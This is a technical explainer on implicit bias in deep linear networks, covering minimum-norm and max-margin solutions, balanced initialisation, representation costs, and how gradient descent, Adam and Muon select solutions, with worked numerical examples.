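# Implicit bias toward low-rank and max-margin solutions in deep linear models: the roles of depth, initialisation scale and generalisation

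## What is being asked, and the tools the answers use

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, with no penalty added to the loss. It matters whenever a model has more adjustable weights than training examples, because many settings of the weights then reach zero training error but give different predictions on new inputs. The starting point, the update rule and the way the weights enter the model determine which of these settings training reaches.

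Implicit bias is hard to calculate in neural networks, but it also occurs in a much simpler family of models, whose predictions are linear in the input and whose weights form a product of several matrices.

### One equation in two unknowns

A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ has a single training example, the input (2, 1) with label 2. The model fits this example when 2w₁ + w₂ = 2. The solutions form a line, which contains (0, 2), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (3, −4).

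Suppose gradient descent on half the squared error starts from w = (0, 0). The gradient is r · (2, 1), where r = 2w₁ + w₂ − 2 is the residual, so each update is a multiple of the input vector (2, 1). The weights therefore stay on the ray c · (2, 1), which meets the line of solutions at c = 0.4, and training ends at (0.8, 0.4).

That point has the smallest Euclidean norm of any solution, about 0.89. The solution (1, 0) has norm 1, but its absolute values have the smallest sum of any solution, 1, compared with 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4). It is also sparse, since it gives the second input zero weight.

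The argument carries over to any number of examples and weights. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the same equation, up to scale and order, and gives the general proof. Gradient descent's updates stay in the span of the training inputs. Any other solution differs from the one in that span by a vector z orthogonal to every training input, which adds ‖z‖² to the squared norm by Pythagoras. So gradient descent from zero, if it fits the data, reaches the solution of least Euclidean norm. Ridge regression, which explicitly penalises the squared norm, tends to the same solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. If training starts elsewhere, it finds the solution nearest to the start, as Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*.

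Classification has a matching pair of answers. When labels are +1 or −1, only the direction of w affects the predicted class, and the natural measure of a good fit is the margin, which is the smallest score y · (w·x) over the training examples when w has unit norm. The margin depends on which norm is used. For a single training example with input (2, 1) and label +1, the best direction among vectors of unit Euclidean norm is that of (0.8, 0.4), with margin √5 ≈ 2.24. Among vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to 1, the best is (1, 0), with margin 2.

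Replacing each weight with a product of parameters, or the whole weight vector with a product of matrices, does not change the line of solutions. Which point on that line does training reach after the replacement?

### Products of layers

A deep linear network of depth N computes

f(x) = W_N W_{N−1} ⋯ W₁ x

with no nonlinearity between the layers. Multiplying out the layers gives the product matrix W, which alone determines the predictions. Depth N = 1 is an ordinary linear model. So long as no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, every matrix W is available at every depth, so extra layers add nothing to what the model can express.

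The extra layers change training a great deal. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, compare squared-error regression on W directly, which has a single minimiser given enough data, with the same regression on the layers. The layered problem has infinitely many minimisers, none of them isolated, because replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the product unchanged. It also has saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall, and its weights follow nonlinear differential equations. Researchers study deep linear models because their predictions are simple enough to analyse completely, while their training shares the nonconvexity and surplus of weights found in real networks. Vardi describes them as a first step towards nonlinear networks, but results about them do not transfer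 automatically.

Most theorems concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Each layer then moves at the rate dW_l/dt = −∂ℓ/∂W_l, where ℓ is the loss. Let G stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product matrix, the quantity an ordinary linear model would follow. The chain rule gives

dW_l/dt = −(W_N ⋯ W_{l+1})ᵀ G (W_{l−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ.

The rate at which each layer changes depends on all the other layers, so their initial size matters. The initialisation scale, α, measures that size, but papers differ on whether α refers to one layer or to the product of all the layers. These can be very different, since three layers of size 0.1 have a product of size about 0.001.

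Singular values describe a matrix's size and complexity. Any matrix is a sum of terms σ_r u_r v_rᵀ, where the u_r are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the v_r, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are nonnegative. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Since training rarely produces exact zeros, experimenters often use the effective rank, a continuous count of the non-negligible singular values. It is usually defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. For example, a matrix with two equal nonzero singular values and no others has effective rank 2, but if the second is much smaller than the first, the effective rank is only slightly above 1.

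### What training conserves

Multiply the rate for layer l+1 on the left by W_{l+1}ᵀ, and the rate for layer l on the right by W_lᵀ. Both products come out as

−(W_N ⋯ W_{l+1})ᵀ G (W_l ⋯ W₁)ᵀ,

so W_{l+1}ᵀ (dW_{l+1}/dt) = (dW_l/dt) W_lᵀ. Add to each side its own transpose. The left becomes the time derivative of W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1}, the right that of W_l W_lᵀ. Their difference,

W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ,

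therefore stays constant throughout training, whatever the data and whatever the differentiable loss.

If the difference is zero at the start for every pair of neighbouring layers, the start is balanced and gradient flow keeps it balanced. Neighbouring layers then have the same singular values, and the left singular vectors of each layer align with the right singular vectors of the next. The singular values of each layer are the N-th roots of those of the product. Starting all layers at the identity satisfies the condition exactly. Small random layers satisfy it approximately, because the differences begin at order α² and stay there while the layers themselves grow to ordinary size.

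### The equation for the product matrix

Under a balanced start the layers drop out of the description. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, proved that the product matrix obeys an equation of its own:

dW/dt = −Σ_{l=1}^{N} (W Wᵀ)^((N−l)/N) · G · (Wᵀ W)^((l−1)/N).

Term l is the part of dW/dt that comes from the change in layer l. Its left factor is the product of the layers above l times the transpose of that product, and its right factor comes from the layers below. Balance turns these factors into powers of W Wᵀ and Wᵀ W. With two layers, for example, W Wᵀ = W₂ W₁ W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ = W₂ W₂ᵀ W₂ W₂ᵀ, so W₂ W₂ᵀ is the square root of W Wᵀ. A power of zero means the identity, and for N = 1 the equation reduces to dW/dt = −G.

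The two factors rescale the gradient according to what the product already contains. Split G into components along the matrices u_r v_sᵀ built from the singular vectors of W. The equation multiplies each component by

Σ_{l=1}^{N} σ_r^(2(N−l)/N) · σ_s^(2(l−1)/N),

which is large where σ_r and σ_s are large. For r = s this is N σ_r^(2−2/N), the factor that governs how fast an individual singular value grows. At depth 2 a singular value of 1 moves a hundred times as fast as one of 0.01 under equal gradients; at depth 3, about 460 times. Directions that have grown go on growing, and those near zero barely move.

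The equation does not include the widths of the hidden layers. Arora, Cohen and Hazan tested this, along with the assumptions of small steps and near-balance, on a regression task with 2,565 gas-sensor readings of 128 features each. Networks of depth 2 and 3 had almost the same training curves as a one-layer model trained with the rescaled gradient, and hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 behaved similarly.

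With one output, W is a single row w and the equation becomes

dw/dt = −‖w‖^(2−2/N) · (g + (N−1) · g_w),

where g is the ordinary gradient and g_w its projection onto the direction of w. Depth makes the speed depend on the norm of w and amplifies motion along the current direction. For N > 2, Arora and colleagues proved that no function of w has the bracketed field, with its factor ‖w‖^(2−2/N), as its gradient, provided the original gradient is continuous near w = 0 and nonzero there. Adding a penalty to the loss of a one-layer model therefore cannot reproduce the path.

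The theorem concerns the path, but the end point here also has a simple description. g contributes nothing to the part of w outside the span of the training inputs, so that part changes only through g_w. Comparing its growth rate with that of ‖w‖ shows that it scales as ‖w‖^(1−1/N). If the product starts with norm ε, the outside part ends no larger than ε^(1/N) · ‖w‖^(1−1/N), which vanishes as ε goes to zero. So on the opening problem, a fully connected network of any depth, from a small balanced start, still ends near (0.8, 0.4), the answer without factored weights, provided it fits the equation.

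### The cheapest way to build a matrix

Factoring does change what it costs to represent a given W, if cost means the sum of the squares of all the weights. The least total over all ways of writing W as a product of N layers is

N · Σ_r σ_r^(2/N).

This total is reached when every layer has the singular values σ_r^(1/N) and the singular vectors are aligned so that they cancel between neighbouring layers. Each of the N layers then has squared norm Σ_r σ_r^(2/N). No other factorisation has a smaller total. For a single number σ = a₁a₂⋯a_N, this follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, by which a₁² + … + a_N² is at least N · σ^(2/N). For matrices, Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, use the classical fact that, for every k, the product of the k largest singular values of W is at most the product, over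 all layers, of their k largest. It follows that Σ_r σ_r(W)^(2/N) is at most Σ_r Π_l σ_r(W_l)^(2/N). Applying the inequality of means to each r then shows that the second sum is at most 1/N times the total of the squared layer norms.

At depth 2 the sum is the nuclear norm, Σσ_r, a standard convex substitute for rank. In general it is the p-th power of the Schatten-p quasi-norm, (Σσ_r^p)^(1/p), with p = 2/N. This is not a true norm when p is below 1, because the triangle inequality fails. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, state the formula for the mean squared layer norm, which removes the factor N, and note that the cost is nonconvex beyond depth 2 and tends to the rank as depth grows. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) gives the formula for the total, which keeps the factor N.

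Three matrices with the same nuclear norm show what depth does to the ordering.

| Singular values | Mean cost, N = 1 (Σσ²) | Mean cost, N = 2 (Σσ) | Mean cost, N = 3 (Σσ^(2/3)) | Effective rank | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 2, 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1 |

With one layer, the penalty is lowest when the singular values are equal. With two layers it is the same in every row, and with three it is lowest at rank one.

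The layout of the layers matters as much as their number. In a fully connected network with one output, the product of the layers is a vector w, whose only singular value is its Euclidean norm. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces w is therefore N‖w‖^(2/N), so the same solution w minimises it at every depth N. If every layer must be diagonal, and summing the coordinates at the end adds nothing to the total, each w_i is a product of its own N weights and the smallest sum is N · Σ|w_i|^(2/N). On the opening problem at depth 2, the fully connected network has a smaller sum for (0.8, 0.4) than for (1, 0), at 1.79 compared with 2. The diagonal network has a smaller sum for (1, 0), at 2 compared with 2.4.

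Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Kamber and Parhi show that minimising squared error plus λ/N times this sum over N layers gives the same product matrices as minimising squared error plus λ · Σσ_r^(2/N) directly over W. The minimising layers are balanced, which they credit to Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025). Weight decay also reduces imbalance during training, because adding a penalty of (γ/2) times the sum of squares makes the otherwise conserved difference shrink as e^(−2γt).

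When the training data are a complete target matrix, the minimiser shares the target's singular vectors, so the penalty acts on each singular value separately. By Kamber and Parhi's formula with λ = 1, a depth-2 network sets every target singular value below 0.5 to zero, and the fitted value rises continuously from zero above that cut-off. At depth 3, the cut-off is 0.88, and the fitted value jumps from 0 to 0.44 as the target's singular value crosses it.

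Training without weight decay need not minimise the same cost. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) studies the recovery of a matrix from linear measurements of its entries, with measurement matrices that commute and every layer starting at α times the identity. It proves that if the solution in the limit as α goes to zero exists and fits the measurements, it has the least nuclear norm among the positive semidefinite matrices that fit. This holds at depth 2 and at every greater depth. The paper then constructs measurements for which training ends at the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 0, …, 0, although adding a small ε to two off-diagonal entries would fit equally well. That addition would change the nonzero singular values from 1 and 1, as in the first row of the table, to 1 + ε and 1 − ε, which lowers the cost at every depth above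 2. The cost formula is therefore a theorem only about penalised training, and applying it to other training is a conjecture that has to be justified for each model.

### Kernel and rich regimes

The remaining tool concerns the size of the start. Consider one weight written as a product, w = uv, trained to make w equal to 1. Under gradient flow on half the squared error,

dw/dt = (1 − w) · (u² + v²).

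An ordinary linear weight would obey dw/dt = 1 − w. The extra factor u² + v² is a speed that training itself can alter. Start at u = α and v = 0, so that α measures a single layer and the product begins at zero. The conserved quantity is now u² − v² = α², and squaring gives

u² + v² = √(α⁴ + 4w²).

With α = 10, the speed rises from 100 to 100.02 by the time w reaches 1. The weight v has moved by about 0.1 and u hardly at all, and the model has behaved throughout like its linearisation at initialisation. With α = 0.1, the speed grows about two-hundredfold, from 0.01 to nearly 2, and u grows tenfold.

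Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, describe the two cases using the tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. In the scalar example it is u² + v². In the kernel regime, the tangent kernel stays essentially constant. The model is then linear in its weights with fixed features, so, as in the opening problem, training finds the zero-error predictor nearest to the start, in a norm that the initial kernel determines. In the rich regime, the weights start small and change substantially, the kernel changes with them, and the bias need not correspond to any kernel norm. For a model whose output scales as the D-th power of its weights, the initial kernel scales as α^(2(D−1)). Large α leads to the kernel regime under technical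 conditions, a result Woodworth and colleagues credit to Chizat and co-authors.

A single weight has only one solution to reach, so it takes two to see the effect on selection. Write w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂ in the equation 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, and start both pairs at (α, 0). Each weight now has its own speed, √(α⁴ + 4w_i²). For large α the speeds are equal and constant, and the path is that of the ordinary linear model. For small α each speed is soon close to 2|w_i|, so the weight with the larger input coefficient pulls ahead and its lead feeds on itself. The solution has a closed form in hyperbolic sines, which gives these end points:

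- α = 10: (0.800, 0.400)
- α = 1: (0.829, 0.342)
- α = 0.1: (0.975, 0.049)

As α goes to zero, the end point approaches (1, 0), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. With the model, equation and training rule fixed, shrinking the starting weights therefore moves the end point from the dense solution to the sparse one. A fully connected network with one output still reaches the dense solution when it starts from small, balanced weights.

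## Logistic regression on separable data

Logistic regression on separable data has no end point, unlike the regression problem of the previous section, where training ended at a point on the line of solutions. An example with input x and label y = ±1 has score u = y(w·x) and loss log(1 + e^(−u)), and training minimises the sum of the losses over the examples. The data are separable if some vector w* gives every example a positive score. Doubling w* then lowers the loss without changing any predicted class, so no finite w* can be the minimiser.

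No finite w is a stationary point. The inner product of w* with the gradient at w is the sum of ℓ′(w·x_n)(w*·x_n), where x_n is the n-th input multiplied by its label. Every term is negative because ℓ′ < 0 and w*·x_n > 0, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if every score w·x_n goes to infinity.

The weights do not converge, but their direction w/‖w‖ may, and the predicted classes depend only on that direction. The loss tends to zero along every separating direction, so it does not determine a unique one.

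### The theorem and its argument

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small fixed step follows

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector, in Euclidean norm, with ŵ·x_n ≥ 1 for every example. This is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method that maximises the margin explicitly. The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every separable dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w therefore tends to that of ŵ, which has the largest Euclidean margin, 1/‖ŵ‖.

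The slope of the logistic loss is close to −e^(−u) when the score u is large. Suppose the direction of w converges, so that w(t) is g(t)w∞ plus a remainder that is small compared with g(t). Each update then includes a multiple of x_n for every example n, with a coefficient roughly proportional to e^(−g(t) w∞·x_n). If two examples have scores 1 and 1.5 under w∞, the first example's coefficient is about 22,000 times the second's when g = 20. As g grows, the updates come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest score, which are the support vectors.

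Each late update is thus a combination of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Since the weights grow without bound, these updates outweigh everything that came before, and w∞ must itself be such a combination. Rescaled so that its smallest score is 1, it satisfies

ŵ = Σ c_n x_n, with c_n ≥ 0, and c_n = 0 wherever ŵ·x_n > 1.

These are the first-order (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the shortest vector whose scores are all at least 1. That problem is convex, so the vector that meets them is the solution.

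The log t factor makes the growth rate of w match the size of the update. If w is ŵ log t plus a constant, a support vector contributes e^(−log t) = 1/t to the update, up to a constant factor, and ŵ log t also grows at rate 1/t. An example with score 1 + δ, where δ > 0, contributes t^(−(1+δ)), which has a finite sum over time and so affects only the residual ρ(t). The full proof substitutes the formula for w into the update and bounds the growth of ρ(t), without assuming that the direction converges.

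The theorem applies to predictors without an intercept. Adding one as a constant input includes its square in the quantity being minimised, so the result differs slightly from the usual support vector machine. The theorem also requires the step size to be below a bound set by the curvature of the loss and the largest singular value of the data.

### How far the direction is after a million steps

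For two examples, (2, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, the shortest vector that gives each a score of at least 1 is ŵ = (0.5, 1), at 63.4° to the first axis. Each example involves a different weight, so the weights train separately. Starting from zero with step size 1, they closely follow w₁ = ½ log(1 + 4t) and w₂ = log(1 + t).

| Steps | Weights | Training loss | Angle | Distance from limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
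| 10³ | (4.15, 6.91) | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 59.0° | 4.4° |
| 10⁶ | (7.60, 13.82) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 61.2° | 2.3° |

Between the two rows, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 but the angular error only halves. Getting within 1° of the limit would take about 5 × 10¹³ steps.

For large t, the weights are approximately (0.5, 1) log t + (0.69, 0). The residual (0.69, 0) arises because the first input is twice as long as the second, so its score rises sooner and w₁ gains an extra ½ log 4 ≈ 0.69. This residual stays constant, so the error in direction shrinks only because log t grows, which explains the delay.

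The general rates match this example. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t, while the distance between w/‖w‖ and its limit falls like 1/log t, or log log t/log t on exceptional datasets. The margin approaches its maximum at the rate 1/log t. They also give a construction showing that these rates are tight, except possibly for the log log factors.

If ŵ misclassifies even one example held out of training, the growing norm makes the loss on that example rise like log t. The validation loss, which is measured on these held-out examples, can therefore rise while the share of errors falls. When Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image set, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The theorem does not cover training all the layers of such a network, so the experiment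 illustrates the effect but does not confirm the explanation.

### The starting point and the tail of the loss

With squared error, any part of the starting weights orthogonal to the inputs remains in the final solution. With logistic loss it also remains, but the rest of the weight vector keeps growing, so the orthogonal part's effect on the direction shrinks to zero. The effect of any starting weight along the inputs fades even faster, because an example with a high score contributes almost no gradient. In the two-example problem, starting at (3, 0) instead of (0, 0) changes w₁ by only about 0.05 after 10³ steps. The initialisation scale therefore doesn't affect the limiting direction of a plain linear classifier, though it can affect how long training takes to get near it.

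This conclusion depends on how quickly the loss flattens at high scores. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) write the slope of the loss at score u as −e^(−f(u)). They show that gradient descent still converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction if f grows faster than log u, so that the slope shrinks faster than any inverse power of u. Their theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights and gradients converge in direction, and that f meets some regularity conditions. It does not extend to losses with polynomial tails.

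The two examples above show why. Suppose the loss has slope −u^(−2) at high scores. The two scores then obey du₁/dt = 4u₁^(−2) and du₂/dt = u₂^(−2), and their ratio tends to 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59. The weights approach the direction (0.79, 1), at 51.6° instead of the max-margin 63.4°. With an exponential tail, the same factor of 4 leads to a fixed difference of log 4 between the scores, which becomes negligible relative to the scores as both grow.

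The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), is flat once the score u reaches 1, so gradient descent typically stops at a finite minimiser that depends on the initialisation.

Of the loss tails that Nacson and colleagues analyse, the exponential tail gives the fastest margin convergence at a fixed step size, but the rate is still only 1/log t. Changing the step size helps more than changing the tail. When each step is divided by the size of the gradient, vanishing gradients no longer slow the growth of the weight norm, and the margin error falls like log t/√t. Later work on normalised steps improved this to 1/t.

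### The optimiser sets the norm

The Euclidean norm appears in these results because of gradient descent, since the examples alone do not favour any norm. Steepest descent generalises gradient descent to other norms. Given a norm and a gradient G, it finds the matrix or vector Δ of norm at most 1 that has the largest inner product with G, and subtracts ηΔ from the weights. For the Euclidean norm, Δ is the normalised gradient. For the max-norm (the largest absolute entry), Δ contains the sign of each entry of G, which gives sign descent. For the spectral norm (the largest singular value), Δ = UVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition.

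Steepest descent maximises the margin in the same norm that defines its steps. To see why, suppose the loss is exponential, averaged over n examples, and let γ be the largest margin in that norm. The best separator has norm 1 and gives every example a score of at least γ, so its inner product with the negative gradient is at least γ times the loss. The steepest descent direction has at least as large an inner product, because it maximises this quantity over all directions of norm 1. If the steps are small and add up to S, −log(loss) therefore grows to at least about γS. The smallest score is at least −log(loss) − log n, and the norm of the weights is at most S plus its starting value. The margin is the smallest score divided by the norm of the weights, so it tends to γ as S grows.

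The opening section's single example, (2, 1) with label +1, distinguishes the vector cases, and the matrix example diag(2, 1) does the same for the spectral norm.

| Method | Norm of the margin | Example | Direction from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Coordinate descent (largest entry only) | Sum of absolute values | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Sign descent | Max-norm | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
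| Spectral descent | Spectral | diag(2, 1) | Identity matrix |

Gunasekar and co-authors proved the general result for steepest descent on the exponential loss in 2018. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, extended it to multiple classes and cross-entropy loss. In this setting the weights form a matrix, and the margin is the smallest difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score. Sign descent maximises the max-norm margin, and spectral descent maximises the spectral-norm margin. With a suitable decreasing step size, the error of each method falls like 1/√t after t steps. The result for spectral descent applies to an idealised form of Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks that performs the same operation on a running average of the gradient.

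Adam, the most widely used optimiser in deep learning, behaves much like sign descent. It keeps running averages m of the gradient and v of its square, entry by entry, with memory parameters β₁ and β₂, and updates

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε).

The stability constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to the gradient and √v is close to its absolute value, so each entry of m/√v is close to ±1. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam with ε = 0 reaches the largest max-norm margin when every update uses the whole dataset. The proof requires β₁ ≤ β₂, an initial gradient with no zero entries, and a learning rate that decreases to zero slowly enough for its sum to diverge. It also requires a technical condition that the usual polynomial schedules satisfy. With learning rate t^(−a), the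 error falls as a power of t if a < 1 and like 1/log t if a = 1.

### Adam's exceptions

Earlier theorems gave a different, Euclidean limit for Adam because they assumed a fixed, positive stability constant ε. The gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so the denominator of Adam's update approaches a constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out when this happens for full-batch training with β₁ ≤ β₂ and learning rates proportional to t^(−a), where 1/3 < a ≤ 1. At a = 1/2, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order log²(1/ε). If no classifier is optimal in both norms, moving the classifier itself clearly towards the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that is a power of 1/ε. By the time the updates change, the weights have a norm of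 order log(1/ε), and later movement grows only logarithmically with the sum of the learning rates. At a = 1, the number of steps in this second stage is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

Their experiments used eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. With the smallest ε, 10⁻¹¹, after the updates had become nearly proportional to the gradient, 83% of the gap remained between the best Euclidean margin of any max-norm solution and the maximum Euclidean margin. When ε is small, the max-norm theorem can therefore describe a long stretch of training better than the theorem about the eventual limit.

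Using one example at a time can remove the max-norm bias even at ε = 0. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam when it cycles through the examples. The average v then accumulates the squares of individual gradients, which can differ greatly from the square of their sum. Their clearest case is data in which the entries of each input all have the same absolute value:

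(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4).

Every squared gradient has equal entries here, so v is the same for every weight and dividing by √v changes only the length of the update. Per-sample Adam then reaches the Euclidean max-margin direction, in which the second weight is 0.68 times the first. Full-batch Adam instead tends toward a max-norm solution, and every such solution makes those two weights equal. The theorem assumes that β₁ ≤ β₂, that the loss goes to zero, and that the learning rate falls as t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1.

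For general data, Baek and colleagues analyse a simplified algorithm that approximates per-sample Adam when β₂ is close to 1. If the algorithm converges in direction, its limit maximises a margin whose norm depends on the dataset and can be Euclidean, max-norm or neither. By contrast, sign descent with momentum keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if the momentum parameter is close enough to 1.

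Momentum matters for the whole steepest-descent family. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, constructed data on which normalised steepest descent without momentum fails when each update uses only a mini-batch. Adding momentum restores an approximately maximal margin, and the gap to the maximum vanishes as the batch grows or the momentum parameter approaches 1. Correcting each mini-batch gradient with a full gradient computed at the start of the epoch restores the exact full-batch bias at any batch size, but slows convergence.

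The learning-rate schedule is another condition. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analyse full-batch Adam in continuous time, with ε = 0 and a learning rate proportional to t^b. For a plain linear classifier there are three cases:

- b < 0: Adam has the max-norm bias, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.
- 0 ≤ b ≤ 1/2, which includes a constant rate: the max-norm bias holds if the gradient's direction converges to a vector with no zero entries. Whether it holds without that condition is open.
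- b > 1/2: no single norm describes the limits. Each run maximises a weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on its own path and hence on the initialisation.

This happens because v discounts past gradients at a fixed exponential rate. When the learning rate grows faster than √t, the gradients shrink so quickly that early gradients keep a lasting share of v. The ratios between the entries of v then stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a different fixed speed for each weight. Few people would train a linear classifier with such a schedule, but for a product of N layers the upper threshold on the exponent of t is 1/N − 1/2, so a constant learning rate already exceeds it at depth 3.

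### Muon with approximate orthogonalisation

Muon's spectral bias depends on computing UVᵀ exactly. The practical algorithm divides the input matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) plus a constant ε, by default 10⁻⁷. It then runs five Newton–Schulz iterations, each of which applies an odd polynomial to the singular values, to bring them close to 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with any fixed number of these iterations and any fixed positive ε, full-batch Muon reaches the Frobenius max-margin direction, as gradient descent does.

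As the gradient G shrinks, Muon's normalised input approaches G/ε, which is close to zero. Muon's odd polynomial is nearly linear near zero, so the update becomes nearly a constant multiple of G. The errors in this approximation are of order ‖G‖² and have a finite sum, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of a gradient-descent path. Because both paths go to infinity, they have the same limiting direction.

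The theorem requires a small constant step size, at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the logistic loss without momentum, with the default polynomial and constant and inputs of unit norm. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In experiments on the single example diag(2, 1) with the exponential loss, Wu and colleagues used a step size of 0.05, well above their bound for that loss, and the ratio of the two diagonal weights still approached the Frobenius value of 2.

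Setting ε to zero does not recover the spectral solution, which has ratio 1. On the same example, five iterations of the default polynomial give a ratio between 5/9 and 3/4, so the direction is not optimal in either norm. More iterations would not necessarily help, because repeatedly applying the polynomial does not converge to 1.

With a cubic polynomial, which does converge, Wu and colleagues recover the spectral bias at fixed ε by letting the number of iterations grow logarithmically during training. Their theorem assumes the exponential loss, no momentum and step sizes proportional to 1/t. The schedule requires 69 iterations at training step 10⁶, compared with the usual five. For the default polynomial, they prove recovery only when ε varies with the gradient and a random draw. The case of a fixed positive ε remains open.

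## Deep fully connected networks with one output, trained to classify

Gradient descent on logistic regression converges in direction to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. The limiting direction stays the same when a product of fully connected layers replaces the weight vector, provided the network has one output. The last layer W_N is then a single row, so the product of all N layers is a row vector w.

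In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this for the exponential loss at any depth, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and the gradient with respect to w both converge in direction. No one can check these assumptions before training. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) replaced them with conditions on the data, the loss and the starting point, and also described what happens to the individual layers.

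### The alignment theorem

For gradient flow on separable data, Ji and Telgarsky proved four things:

- The loss goes to zero and the norm of every layer goes to infinity.
- Each layer, divided by its Frobenius norm, approaches a rank-one matrix u_l v_lᵀ, where u_l and v_l are the layer's top left and right singular vectors.
- Neighbouring layers align: |v_{l+1}·u_l| tends to 1.
- With the exponential or logistic loss, w/‖w‖ approaches the Euclidean max-margin direction.

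The first three results hold for any loss that has a continuous, negative slope and tends to zero at high scores and to infinity at low ones. The fourth holds for almost every dataset whose support vectors span the same space as the whole dataset.

The starting point must not be a stationary point of the loss, and its loss must be no higher than that of the zero predictor. Setting W₁ = 0 and giving the other layers a nonzero product satisfies both conditions. Training can fail if the loss condition is violated, as in a network with two scalar weights, f(x) = abx. On the single example x = 1 with label +1, the exponential loss is e^(−ab). If b = −a initially, gradient flow keeps b = −a and shrinks both weights towards zero, so the loss never falls below 1. From any other start, a + b grows in proportion to itself and training succeeds, even if the initial loss is above 1. The two conditions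 are therefore sufficient together, but the loss condition is not necessary.

For gradient descent, the loss must also have bounded slope and curvature, as the logistic loss does, and the steps must shrink as the weights grow. With the logistic loss, the proof allows steps of at most 1/(2.5 N² R^(2N−2)), where N is the depth and R exceeds every layer's norm by at least 1. At depth 3, this limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ for R = 3 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for R = 10.

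### Why the layers become rank one

Gradient flow conserves the difference W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ between neighbouring layers. Taking traces shows that the squared Frobenius norms of any two layers differ by a constant. The loss can approach zero only if w grows without bound, which requires the norm of at least one layer to grow without bound. Since the differences between the squared norms are constant, the norms of all the other layers must then grow without bound too.

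The last layer, W_N, is a row vector, so W_NᵀW_N has rank one. The matrix W_{N−1}W_{N−1}ᵀ equals this growing rank-one matrix minus a fixed matrix, so one singular value of W_{N−1} grows while the others stay bounded. The top left singular vector of W_{N−1} turns towards the direction of W_N. The matrix W_{N−1}ᵀW_{N−1} is then a growing rank-one matrix plus a bounded remainder, so the same argument applies to W_{N−2} and each earlier layer down to W₁.

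Ji and Telgarsky put this as a bound for every layer,

‖W_l‖_F² − σ₁(W_l)² ≤ D,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and D depends only on the initial weights. A balanced start has D = 0, so all its layers have rank one from the beginning. If D = 1, a layer with squared norm 100 has at least 99% of it in the top singular value.

Alignment also helps prove that the loss goes to zero. Layers with large weights can have a small product if each one nearly cancels the output of the one below, and training could then stall. Aligned layers cannot cancel this way, so the gradient stays large until the loss is small.

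The smaller singular values do not have to shrink. With the single training example (2, 1), every update to W₁ is a column times the row (2, 1), so the part of W₁ orthogonal to that row never changes. That part becomes negligible only relative to the part that grows.

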